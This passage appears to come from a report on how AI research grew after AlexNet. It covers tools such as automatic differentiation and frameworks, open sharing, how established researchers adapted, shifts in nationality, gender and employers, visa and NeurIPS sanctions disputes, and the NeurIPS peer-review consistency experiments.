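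Few teams entered the contest before this result. The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists 11 teams in 2010, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012. The number rose to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. One came from Andrew Howard, the only member of the team Andrew Howard Consulting, and its error of 13.6% was lower than AlexNet's the year before.

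According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest as 28.2% in 2010, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the task. A trained person's error rate is about 5%.

Before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland built a similar network, DanNet, which won four contests in 2011. Those contests used smaller datasets, and most computer vision researchers carried on as before. They found it harder to dismiss AlexNet's large lead on a more difficult test that several rival groups had tried and failed to master.

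### What a newcomer needed in 2010 and in 2018

Training an image classifier involved roughly the same tasks in 2018 as in 2010, but most of them had become far easier:

| Task | About 2010 | About 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how to adjust the weights | Derive formulas by hand, then program them | Let a software framework do it |
| Run the network on a GPU | Write specialised code | Use the framework's ready-made routines |
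| Find data | Use a small public dataset, or collect and label images | Download ImageNet or another large dataset |
| Get hardware | Buy a graphics card | Buy one, rent one or use a limited free service |
| Learn the methods | Study with specialists | Take a free online course and enter public competitions |
| Build on the literature | Read the paper, often without its code | Read the preprint and download its code, or a trained network |

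The first task concerns the gradient, which lists how fast the network's error changes as each weight changes. To train a network, researchers calculate the gradient, adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. They used to derive the gradient formulas for each new model by hand, which *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes as slow and prone to error.

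Researchers had two other ways to compute gradients, but both had drawbacks. They could change each weight slightly, rerun the network and measure the effect on the error. But a network the size of AlexNet would need about 60 million runs for a single gradient, and training requires a new gradient at every step. Algebra software could derive exact formulas, but these can become exponentially long.

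Automatic differentiation avoids both problems. A computer calculates even a complicated function as a series of simple operations, each of which has a known derivative. The software records these operations as it performs them and then combines their derivatives by the chain rule of calculus. Baydin and colleagues use this function as an example, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

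Working backwards from y, the software finds that x₁ affects the result in two ways. Its effect is 1/x₁ = 0.5 through the logarithm and x₂ = 5 through the product, or 5.5 in total. The effect of x₂ is x₁ = 2 through the product and −cos(5) ≈ −0.28 through the sine, or about 1.72 in total. A single backward pass gives both derivatives, and one pass would also be enough for millions of weights. Back-propagation, the training method that revived neural networks in the 1980s, is a special case of this technique.

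Automatic differentiation helped most with new network designs, because a researcher could change the program and let the software compute the new gradient. Someone training a standard network in 2010 could already copy the known gradient formulas. Engineers and atmospheric scientists already used the technique widely, but *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) called it "underused, if not unknown" in machine learning.

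Software frameworks, which are packages of tools for building and training networks, made AI research easier to enter as they became simpler to use. Frameworks common in the mid-2010s, such as Theano, Torch and Caffe, often required a lot of routine code and had steep learning curves, according to *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025). Theano users had to define a network in advance as a graph of operations, and Torch users had to work in Lua, a less common programming language. Google's TensorFlow followed, and from January 2017 the Meta-backed PyTorch let researchers write networks as ordinary Python programs.

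PyTorch's developers wrote in *PyTorch* (2019) that it was hard to measure how their design affected ease of use, so they instead counted how often arXiv papers mentioned each framework. These counts show which tool researchers preferred but don't measure how many people became researchers because the tools had improved. No single framework led everywhere, and a 2023 survey of software developers found TensorFlow slightly ahead in industry.

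Frameworks also removed the need to program GPUs directly. Training a network requires huge numbers of multiplications, which a GPU can do at the same time. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs for purposes other than graphics, but using it well took skill. Krizhevsky wrote his own fast convolution routines. Because each of his cards had only 3 gigabytes of memory, he split the network between them, with the halves exchanging data only at certain layers.

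Krizhevsky and colleagues made this code public. Their paper omits the details of one network for lack of space and refers readers to the code, which specifies it exactly. Groups that entered the contest in 2013 could therefore start from working software. By 2018 frameworks included tested routines of this kind, so most users never had to write their own.

A lack of data had also held researchers back. Until shortly before AlexNet, labelled image datasets typically held tens of thousands of pictures, too few to train a network of its size. Few newcomers could have paid people to label a million photographs, but once Li's group had done so, anyone could train on the results.

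Hardware became cheaper. Stanford HAI reproduces an International Energy Agency index in which the cost of GPU computation fell by 99.8% between 2006 and 2024. Newcomers also no longer had to buy a machine. The Stanford statistician David Donoho points out in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that anyone willing to pay can now get computing power immediately. Google's Colab service runs code in a web browser and includes some free GPU time. These savings applied to experiments of modest size, since the cost of training the largest models rose over the same period.

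A newcomer in 2018 also had less to learn before competing. The 2010 ImageNet winners, from the Japanese company NEC and two US universities, converted each photograph into hand-designed measurements of local patterns and textures, encoded these in two ways, and passed the result to a separate statistical classifier. AlexNet learned its own measurements from raw pixels, so its users didn't need many of the older techniques.

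Free online courses, beginning with Andrew Ng's machine-learning course at Stanford in 2011, taught the newer methods to people outside the specialist groups. Competition platforms such as Kaggle gave them problems, data and a public ranking. Donoho wrote in 2023 that organisers in many fields had held thousands of such contests, with millions of entries. Established universities used recent papers as exercises. In 2018 ICLR ran a challenge to reproduce the results in papers submitted to the conference. Most participants were graduate students doing it as the final project of a machine-learning course, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

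A trained network is even more useful to a beginner than its code. The early layers of an image network detect features that are useful for many tasks, so a newcomer can keep them and retrain only the last layer. In AlexNet, 4,096 units feed into a last layer of 1,000 units, one for each category. A newcomer who wanted AlexNet to distinguish ten species of bird could replace that layer with a ten-unit layer. This leaves 40,970 numbers to learn (4,096 × 10 weights and 10 constants) instead of 60 million, which takes far less data and computing time.

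### The growth of open-source AI

The number of public repositories shows how widely people came to share code and models, although it measures projects rather than people. According to Stanford HAI, the software-hosting site GitHub had 1,549 AI-related projects in 2011 and about 5.6 million in 2025, up 23.7% from a year earlier. Most are personal or experimental and attract little attention. Only 206,880, or about 4%, had at least ten "stars", which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

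The United States accounted for nearly 80% of projects with at least ten stars in 2011 and 31.7% in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too high, because many Chinese developers use domestic sites that the count leaves out.

Users of Hugging Face, a public repository of trained models and datasets, uploaded about 71,000 models in 2022, 321,000 in 2023 and nearly 1.2 million in 2025. Dataset uploads rose from about 94,000 in 2023 to nearly 400,000 in 2025. Many uploads adapt an existing model, so a rise in uploads does not imply an equal rise in research. Most of these uploads came after 2022, by which time AI research had already been growing fast for a decade.

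### Donoho's "frictionless reproducibility"

Donoho believes people give deep learning too much credit for AI's progress and too little to the way its researchers share work. He calls their practice "frictionless reproducibility". It combines shared data, shared code that others can run exactly as the original researchers did, and "challenges", which are public tasks with a numerical score and a ranking. "Frictionless" means a researcher can get all of these at once, without asking permission, with a single line of code.

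Donoho explains what goes wrong when one ingredient is absent:

| What researchers share | What is missing | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | An agreed task, so nobody can tell whether a new method is better | Open-ended data analysis |
| Data and a challenge | Code, so others cannot build on the winning method | The $1 million Netflix contest |
| Code and a challenge | Common data, so results are hard to compare | Clinical research with private patient records |

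With all three in place, a researcher can hear of a result, rerun it within minutes, alter it and submit a better score. Others then copy the improvement and try to beat it. Many scientists previously settled for what Donoho calls in-principle reproducibility: they published some code and data and left readers to work out the rest from the article. Anyone who tried to repeat the research ran into undocumented steps, and experienced researchers learned to distrust other groups' results.

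Ease of use can matter as much as quality. Donoho watched a software package called Seurat spread through single-cell biology, which studies gene activity in individual cells. At one meeting, colleagues asked whether they could trust it. A few meetings later, they told him that nobody would take their results seriously without it. Seurat had competitors, but it was the easiest to run on new data.

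Donoho writes that without frictionless reproducibility, far fewer people could have contributed meaningfully to AI research. He also doubts that deep learning itself was essential. He argues that other designs could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012 and might have improved just as quickly with the same investment.

Protein structure prediction fits Donoho's argument poorly. Since 1994 its researchers have held a regular contest, CASP, in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Donoho says that CASP has rigorously followed all three practices (open data, open code and contests), yet he describes decades of gradual improvement before Google's DeepMind entered with "overwhelming computational resources" and won. Sharing was more cumbersome in the 1990s, which may partly explain the slow start. Still, the case suggests that these practices do not produce a boom without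 money and a powerful method.

*19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists sixteen published replies to Donoho's article, including Lorena Barba's "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction". Developers of leading models have since become less open. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's survey, developers withheld the training code for 80 and made it open source for four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Donoho's account fits a newcomer with a modest project much better than it fits work on the largest models.

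### Cheaper entry or stronger demand?

Easier entry and stronger demand from employers would both increase the number of researchers. Stronger demand should also raise pay, whereas easier entry alone should lower it, because more people would compete for the same jobs.

The limited evidence on pay suggests that demand for researchers also drew people into the field. Donoho writes that industrial laboratories, and later almost the whole research world, committed to deep learning, with thousands of hires "at very high salaries" and billions of dollars for pay and computing. This is a general description without a dataset behind it, and the salaries of a few sought-after people may not reflect a typical student's prospects. Google's purchase of DNNresearch, the company of AlexNet's three authors, is an early example of such spending. In Rappa and Debackere's 1990 survey, later arrivals to neural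 networks indicated that demand had also mattered in the field's 1980s revival.

Comparison with other fields suggests that free preprints alone were not enough to multiply a research community. Physicists had them on arXiv from 1991, two decades before AlexNet, and mathematicians also adopted them early. Yet in Contaldi's figures for 2022 to 2025, computer science submissions grew about three times as fast as submissions without a computer science label.

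That comparison covers only the last part of the period, but it shows that preprints alone were not a sufficient cause. They may still have mattered in combination with software, because a reader of an AI preprint can often rerun the experiment on a rented computer. Readers of particle physics preprints can't do the same without access to a particle accelerator.

Similar comparisons weaken the case for other single causes. Automatic differentiation was already common in fluid dynamics and atmospheric science, and neither field had a comparable boom. GPU computation also became cheaper for other fields that could use it. ImageNet was free from the start of the contest, but the number of teams fell after the first year and jumped only after AlexNet won. But AlexNet's code became available at the same time, so the jump could reflect excitement about the result, easier imitation or both.

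The timing also suggests that better tools did not start the growth. Attendance at NeurIPS tripled between 2012 and 2016, before PyTorch existed. Companies that wanted more AI research then paid for some of the tools that made it easier, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. Demand for research therefore helped make research easier, so it is misleading to assign each a separate share of the growth.

The best evidence that entry became easier comes from Li and colleagues, who found that the yearly number of first-time computer science authors on arXiv grew much faster among people from other disciplines than among those who had already published in computer science. Easier tools would help outsiders most, since they lacked the training that the tools replaced. But the same pattern would appear if hospitals and engineering firms had simply found more uses for AI.

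AlexNet's success and the spending that followed probably began the growth, and cheap tools let many more people respond than could have in 2010. Because a tool often reaches one country or subfield before another, researchers could test this by checking whether new authors appear first where the tool arrives first. They could also study a period in which companies cut hiring while tools continued to improve. If demand mattered more than tools, the number of new authors should fall. Linking course enrolments and first papers to local salaries would show whether students respond to pay, and a survey like the one in 1990 could ask recent arrivals why they entered the field.

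### How established researchers responded

AlexNet also made established researchers' knowledge less useful. Specialists in hand-designed image features had spent years acquiring skills that the new method did not need. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, examined how such researchers adapted. They tracked the papers published at NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) until 2022 by 5,359 researchers who had published at least one paper at either conference between 2003 and 2012.

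Their measure of "persistence" is the similarity between a researcher's papers in one year and that researcher's earlier papers. A language model converts each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and a program compares the lists. The program uses equal numbers of old and new papers, because a large collection is hard to compare fairly with a small one. If someone has twenty earlier papers and three new ones, it compares the new ones with three of the twenty chosen at random, then averages the results of 1,000 such draws. Scores run from 0 to 100, with a mean of about 41. A researcher who applied deep learning to an old problem would score lower than one who kept both the problem and the old method.

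Bao and colleagues then related persistence to two outcomes: the number of papers a researcher published at the two conferences that year, and how those papers ranked by citations among all papers at the same conference in the same year. In simplified form, their model is

outcomeᵢₜ = β₁Pᵢₜ + β₂(Pᵢₜ × postₜ) + controls + αᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

Pᵢₜ is the persistence of researcher i in year t, and postₜ is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The term αᵢ accounts for whatever stays constant about a researcher, γₜ accounts for whatever affects everyone in a given year, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The controls cover earlier performance and the number, standing and familiarity of co-authors. The association between persistence and the outcome is β₁ before 2013 and β₁ + β₂ from 2013 onwards.

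Before 2013, persistence, meaning how close researchers stayed to their earlier work, had almost no association with citations. From 2013 on, a persistence score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. The difference in citation rank stayed near zero until 2015, then grew. About 60% of yearly scores after 2012 fell between 25 and 50.

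Part of the penalty could come from the topics, since papers on an unfashionable subject attract fewer citations whoever writes them. When Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic from the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. Dropout could also distort the result, because the number of researchers in the sample who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. The penalty grew slightly when Bao and colleagues added those who had left back into the data and assumed their performance had stayed the same.

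A third check gave weaker support. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that persistence lowered citations.

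They report that previously successful researchers and members of long-standing teams adapted more slowly. Success here mainly means publishing a lot. One extra paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score 3.2 points higher, while a citation rank 50 points higher was associated with an increase of less than one point. Large teams, and teams whose members had often worked together, also stayed closer to their earlier subjects. This may have been a reasonable choice rather than stubbornness, since the most prolific researchers had the most to lose by retraining.

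These estimates compare each researcher with the same person in other years, because αᵢ removes permanent differences between people. They show that people changed direction less after a productive year. They support less strongly the claim that eminent researchers as a group changed direction less than obscure ones, though a simple comparison without these adjustments points the same way.

Earlier research by Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders move into a field after one of its star researchers dies. Bao and colleagues argue that deep learning created a similar opening while the stars were still working. Established researchers kept publishing but received less recognition for work on their familiar subjects, and less successful colleagues risked less output by switching. Those who moved furthest from their earlier work saw the largest gains in citations.

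All 5,359 people in the study had published at a leading conference before 2013, so even the lower-status researchers were already in the field, and the study did not track anyone who arrived after AlexNet. Newcomers may well have benefited from the same opportunity, since they had no older expertise to give up, but the study did not test this.

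## Where the newcomers came from, 2013 to 2026

Newcomers to AI research differed greatly from existing researchers in country and discipline, but hardly at all in gender. The change in employers is harder to interpret, because companies came to hire most new AI PhD graduates but now account for fewer of the most-cited papers.

### More authors from China, and more who stay there

The best series on nationality covers the authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, compiled it for the 2019 and 2022 conferences and closed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, extends it to the 2025 conference. Both groups looked up where each author works and where the author took a first degree, which stands in for country of origin. The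 2019 figures below are those that Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) give in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 figures are the least certain. Ma and Yang put 46% of that year's authors in the United States and 27% in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% and 28%. By either estimate, the number of authors working in China overtook the number working in the United States between 2022 and 2025.

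The shift is too large to be due to chance. The 29% for 2019 came from a sample of 675 authors, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. For 2025, Ma and Yang used AI tools to classify more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, so the margin is about one point. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a separate count by The Economist, in which half of those presenting at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China. That is lower than Ma and Yang's 57%, but The Economist's comparison starts from the same 29% in 2019.

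Migration still favours the United States. The two ways of counting a country's authors are linked:

share by workplace = share by origin + (net gain from migration ÷ authors sampled)

About 13% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States. The country's net gain of 2,145 people, in a sample of roughly 10,300, raises its share by 21 points, to the 34% in the table. China's net loss of 1,729 people lowers its share by about 17 points, from 57% to roughly 40%, but more of the authors still work there than in any other country. For every American-educated author working in China, 30 Chinese-educated authors worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

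China's gain came mostly from researchers who never left the country. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 still worked for American institutions, 10 worked for Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. One of the 10 was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, in 2023. All 100 had a paper at a leading conference in 2019, so their choices are a poor guide to what today's students will do.

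A much broader survey points to a larger outflow. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, covers 1.6 million AI professionals with public online profiles. The Chinese-educated share of the American AI workforce fell from 10.6% in April 2024 to 7.7% in September 2025, which Interface attributes partly to Beijing's efforts to attract people back. The Indian-educated share rose from 15.6% to 19.0%, but if that rise had reduced every other group's share proportionally, the Chinese-educated share would have fallen only to about 10.2%. Among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, by contrast, the Chinese-educated share rose by four points between 2022 and 2025. Most AI professionals never publish at NeurIPS, so the most accomplished researchers may be staying while others leave or stop coming.

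China's share has also grown by other measures. Stanford HAI finds that authors in China contributed to 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 41 of those from 2024. The American figure fell from 64 to 46. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.) At another AI conference in 2026, about 32% of papers came from the United States and more than half from mainland China and Hong Kong combined, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

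Smaller Asian countries also gained. Ma and Yang rank KAIST, a South Korean university, third in the world for producing NeurIPS authors, up twelve places from 2022. Singapore's two largest universities entered their top twenty, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking. India's share of authors fell by two percentage points.

### How far migration to the United States fell

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The accompanying chart instead plots net flow (arrivals minus departures), averaged over twelve months.

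Net flow can fall sharply while arrivals hold steady. If 1,000 people arrive in a year and 800 leave, the net gain is 200. If departures then rise to 978 while arrivals stay at 1,000, the net gain falls 89%, to 22.

Net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell 92% to 26.0 in 2025, when slightly more people still arrived than left. The chart gives no value for 2017. If the 89% refers to net flow, the 2017 value must have been about 236. The United States was then gaining people faster in 2022 than in 2017, and the whole decline came after 2022.

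Zeki's figures leave out China. They also measure something different from Ma and Yang's net gain of 2,145, which counts moves over whole careers. A country can have many foreign researchers for years after new arrivals have slowed.

Interface found that, for the first time in its data, more AI workers moved from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, another sign of the slowdown.

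### People who use the methods and people who develop them

Many newcomers to computer science on arXiv had published only in other disciplines. Many studies count work that uses machine learning as AI research, along with work that develops it, so they include a hospital team that trains a standard network to read X-rays as well as a team that designs a new kind of network.

In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched OpenAlex for papers that name any of 255 machine-learning techniques in the title or abstract, and found 4.9 million from 1990 to 2025. Computer science accounted for 28% of them, engineering 23% and medicine 15%. None of the other 23 fields accounted for more than about 4%. In the 1990s, such papers made up less than 2% of the literature in every broad domain of science. Their share jumped around 2015, most of all in the physical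 sciences, which in OpenAlex include computer science.

Over the whole period, the techniques appear in 15% of computer science papers, 6% of engineering papers, 5% of neuroscience papers and 3% of medical papers. Medicine contributes so much to the total because it is a huge field, even though most of its researchers do not use machine learning.

The definition is broad enough to include linear and logistic regression, which medical researchers used long before anyone called them machine learning, so an AI researcher would consider some of these papers ordinary statistics. Méndez Isla and colleagues did remove some false matches by ignoring "neural network" in neuroscience, where it may mean a real brain, and "GPT" in pharmacology, where it is the name of a liver enzyme.

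Méndez Isla and colleagues turned titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, as Bao and colleagues did, and averaged them for each field to map how the fields relate. Computer science and engineering form a dense core on the map, and the health sciences form the main area of adoption. The map measures similarity of wording, so it cannot establish who invented a method. Ding and colleagues, whose study Méndez Isla and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence by sorting papers into AI theory, adaptations of existing models, applications of AI as a tool, and discussion. Applications were the largest group across the domains of science.

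This mix differs from that of the 1980s, when physicists and psychologists helped invent the methods. The newer arrivals have made the users of machine learning far more varied, but there is much less evidence that they have done the same for its developers. Some people are both, since a biologist who adapts a network to proteins may develop a new method.

### From universities to companies

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004 and almost 70% did in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

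Established researchers moved as well. Of the 87 Chinese-educated researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the United States, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors and 6 are doctoral students or postdocs. Many had been at universities in 2019. More than half of those at companies work for seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) judged, from limited data, that American demand for AI workers was growing even faster than the number trained by the country's colleges.

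Companies' share of leading papers has since fallen by some measures. Companies produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, not counting papers written jointly with universities. The institution with the most NeurIPS authors was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, according to Ma and Yang. Among all AI papers from 2024 with a known affiliation, universities produced 68%, government bodies 12% and companies 11%. In the United States, the company share is about a quarter.

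Over the same years, companies took over building the leading models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to a university. The list favours organisations that can afford to train large models, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that most of this work happens in industry.

Companies may have become more secretive, which would fit their growing reluctance to release training code. But the number of papers from Chinese universities has risen so fast that the companies' share could have fallen even if companies published as much as before. The lists of cited papers are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

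### Women and other under-represented groups

Women made up about 28% of AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 27% in the United Kingdom, 22% in Germany and 17.5% in Japan, according to the Zeki data that Stanford HAI publishes. Saudi Arabia had the highest share of the 21 countries in the data, at 32%. In almost every country, women's share has stayed flat since 2010.

Women's share of AI researchers stayed flat as the field grew, so the newcomers were about as male as the people they joined. The number of women still grew as fast as the number of men, and a woman entering the field today has many more female colleagues than one who entered in 2010 had then.

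Women hold a smaller share of the more technical AI jobs. Interface finds that in the European Union they hold 36.7% of non-technical or adjacent AI roles, 24.9% of software and data roles, and 20.9% of AI researcher and engineer roles. The true differences may be larger, because random errors in sorting people into these groups make the groups look more alike than they are. Interface sorted people with a language model that classified 80 of 100 test profiles correctly.

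The yearly changes are small and mixed. In Germany, women's share of the most technical jobs fell from 21.4% in April 2024 to 19.3% in September 2025. In France it rose from 23.8% to 24.6%, but Interface suspects this is because fewer foreign workers, who are disproportionately men, were coming. Interface guesses gender from first names, and errors in that method could account for differences this small. Interface's data cover China poorly and Zeki's exclude it, although the largest group of NeurIPS authors now works there.

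Several organisations formed to change who takes part in AI research. Women in Machine Learning, founded by graduate students in 2006, holds an annual workshop, usually alongside NeurIPS, where women present their research and meet mentors. Black in AI, founded in 2017, set out to increase the number of Black people in the field through workshops, mentoring and help with travel and graduate applications. The Deep Learning Indaba, also founded in 2017 and named after a Zulu word for a gathering, aims for Africans to help shape AI rather than only receive it. It brings African students and researchers together on the continent for teaching and collaboration.

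Sub-Saharan Africa remained underrepresented in AI research after the Indaba's founding. The region has roughly 15% of the world's people but accounted for 0.8% of AI papers in 2024 in Stanford HAI's count, or about 1.3% excluding papers whose region is unknown. The trend for Black researchers elsewhere is harder to establish because these counts include country and gender but not race.

NeurIPS now hosts such groups officially. Its October 2026 newsletter describes affinity events at all three of that year's sites, meant to make members' work more visible and help them find a place in the community. NeurIPS also chose six projects from 134 applications for grants to broaden participation, open to anyone from schoolchildren to senior professors (NeurIPS, 2026).

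The flat gender ratio is weak evidence that these efforts failed, because nobody knows what it would have been without them. Workshops for researchers also come late in a career, after a gender gap has already appeared at university. Interface reports that across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, women receive only 22% of bachelor's degrees and 29% of master's degrees in information and communication technology.

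### Visas and fees

Visa rules can keep skilled AI researchers from taking a job or presenting a paper abroad. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee on the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. It also stopped issuing several kinds of visa to citizens of certain countries and proposed fixed limits on how long foreign students may stay. Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students fell by 46% in a year and arrivals of Chinese students by 26%. These restrictions affect a large part of the field, since non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates in the United States, according to the White House.

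China, by contrast, has tried to attract foreign researchers. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, but few foreigners have come so far, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

Conferences are a separate obstacle. *Towards decentralized ML conferences* (2025) argues that large central meetings shut out researchers who lack travel money or a visa, have a disability that prevents travel, or care for someone at home. Early-career researchers who do attend often struggle to meet anyone in the crowd, and many senior scientists have stopped going. Newcomers who miss a conference can still write papers, but they lose a chance to make contacts, which matters most for those who have few.

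### The sanctions link of March 2026

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook for its main track that tied submissions to US sanctions law and linked to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The tool covers several lists. The strictest list covers people and organisations whose assets the United States has frozen and with whom Americans may not generally do business. Others are much narrower, and one only bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies.

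Going by the link, NeurIPS would refuse papers from anyone who appeared in the tool's results. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected, and The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) added the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, described the rule as expanding earlier restrictions.

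US law did not clearly prohibit ordinary peer review involving sanctioned parties. According to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), OFAC said in 2004 that standard peer review and copy-editing were permissible, but that substantially rewriting a paper with a sanctioned party might not be.

The China Computer Federation objected on 25 March. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott. Both bodies withdrew funding for Chinese scientists who had applied to attend, according to The Wire China. An associate professor at the University of Illinois who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020 declined to review again.

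NeurIPS reversed course on the day of the boycott. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to restrict participation beyond what the law required. It changed the text, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology* reports that it also replaced the link with one to a list of sanctioned people and companies. Institutions on that list remain excluded.

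The speed of the reversal reflects how much NeurIPS depends on China. About 41% of its authors work there, so the conference could have lost much of its programme and many of its reviewers in a lasting boycott.

### Three cities

NeurIPS had begun to use more than one site before this dispute. In 2025 it added a site in Mexico City for about 500 people, citing soaring attendance and some attendees' trouble getting visas. The 2026 meeting has its main site in Sydney, from 6 to 12 December, and satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris, from 9 to 13 December.

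Authors told the organisers which city they preferred. If a site filled up, the organisers allocated its places through a partly random procedure that took account of need as well as preference. Presenters could not change city afterwards. NeurIPS calls the process experimental and hopes it will promote fairness. Space was less scarce than the organisers had feared, and after dealing with authors and the waiting lists, they reopened registration for Sydney and Atlanta to the general public.

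The arrangement helps someone who can enter Australia or France but not the United States. It helps less for researchers from most of Africa and South Asia, who need a visa for all three countries. Under NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* (2026), each attendee is responsible for their own visa application. Of the five sites in these two years, only Mexico City was outside a high-income country.

### Did the community become more diverse?

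Between 2019 and 2025, NeurIPS authors became more evenly divided between workplaces in the United States and China, but more of them had taken their first degree in China. The chance that two randomly chosen authors both worked in the United States or both worked in China fell from about 36% to about 28%, while the chance that both had taken their first degree in China rose from 8% to 32%. The share of authors working in China rose from 11% to 41%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 34%. The share working in all other countries combined also fell, from 30% to 25%.

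Disciplinary diversity rose much more clearly among people who apply machine learning than among those who invent its methods. Universities kept writing most of the papers, but companies gained researchers and came to build nearly all the leading models, which narrowed the range of employers doing the most expensive research. The gender balance barely changed in the countries with data, although the community grew fast enough that recruitment alone could have changed it within a few years.

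## How a crowded field selects ideas and checks results, 2014 to 2026

The more papers a field produces, the harder it is for each one to find readers. A new AI paper usually goes first to conference reviewers, because researchers who cannot read everything treat acceptance as a sign that a paper is worth reading. Some readers then cite it, and a few reuse its method, code or data. Authors can also post a preprint, but readers easily overlook preprints by unknown authors.

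### Two committees judge the same papers

In 2014 NeurIPS tested how much a decision depended on which reviewers a paper happened to get. Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs, ran the experiment and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge them independently. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand to give both committees the expertise they needed. Of the chosen papers, 166 completed the process.

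By 2021 NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions, and its chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They made a second copy of a tenth of the papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). They assigned each of these papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided the reviewers at random between the copies. The reviewers did not know that a second copy existed, but the authors did because they had to answer both sets of reviews.

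The two experiments gave nearly the same result:

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawals) | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreements, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreements expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

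The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of all papers but half of the papers each accepted, because both rejected most submissions. At the 2021 rates, each committee would accept 227 out of 1,000 papers. Both would accept 112 of the same papers, and each would accept 115 that the other rejected. They would therefore disagree about 230 papers, which is 23% of all submissions, but the 115 papers accepted by only one committee would be 51% of that committee's acceptances.

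Two committees that each picked 227 papers at random would share about 52 of them, since the second would pick 22.7% of the first one's choices. The real committees shared about half, which is roughly twice the overlap expected by chance but only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

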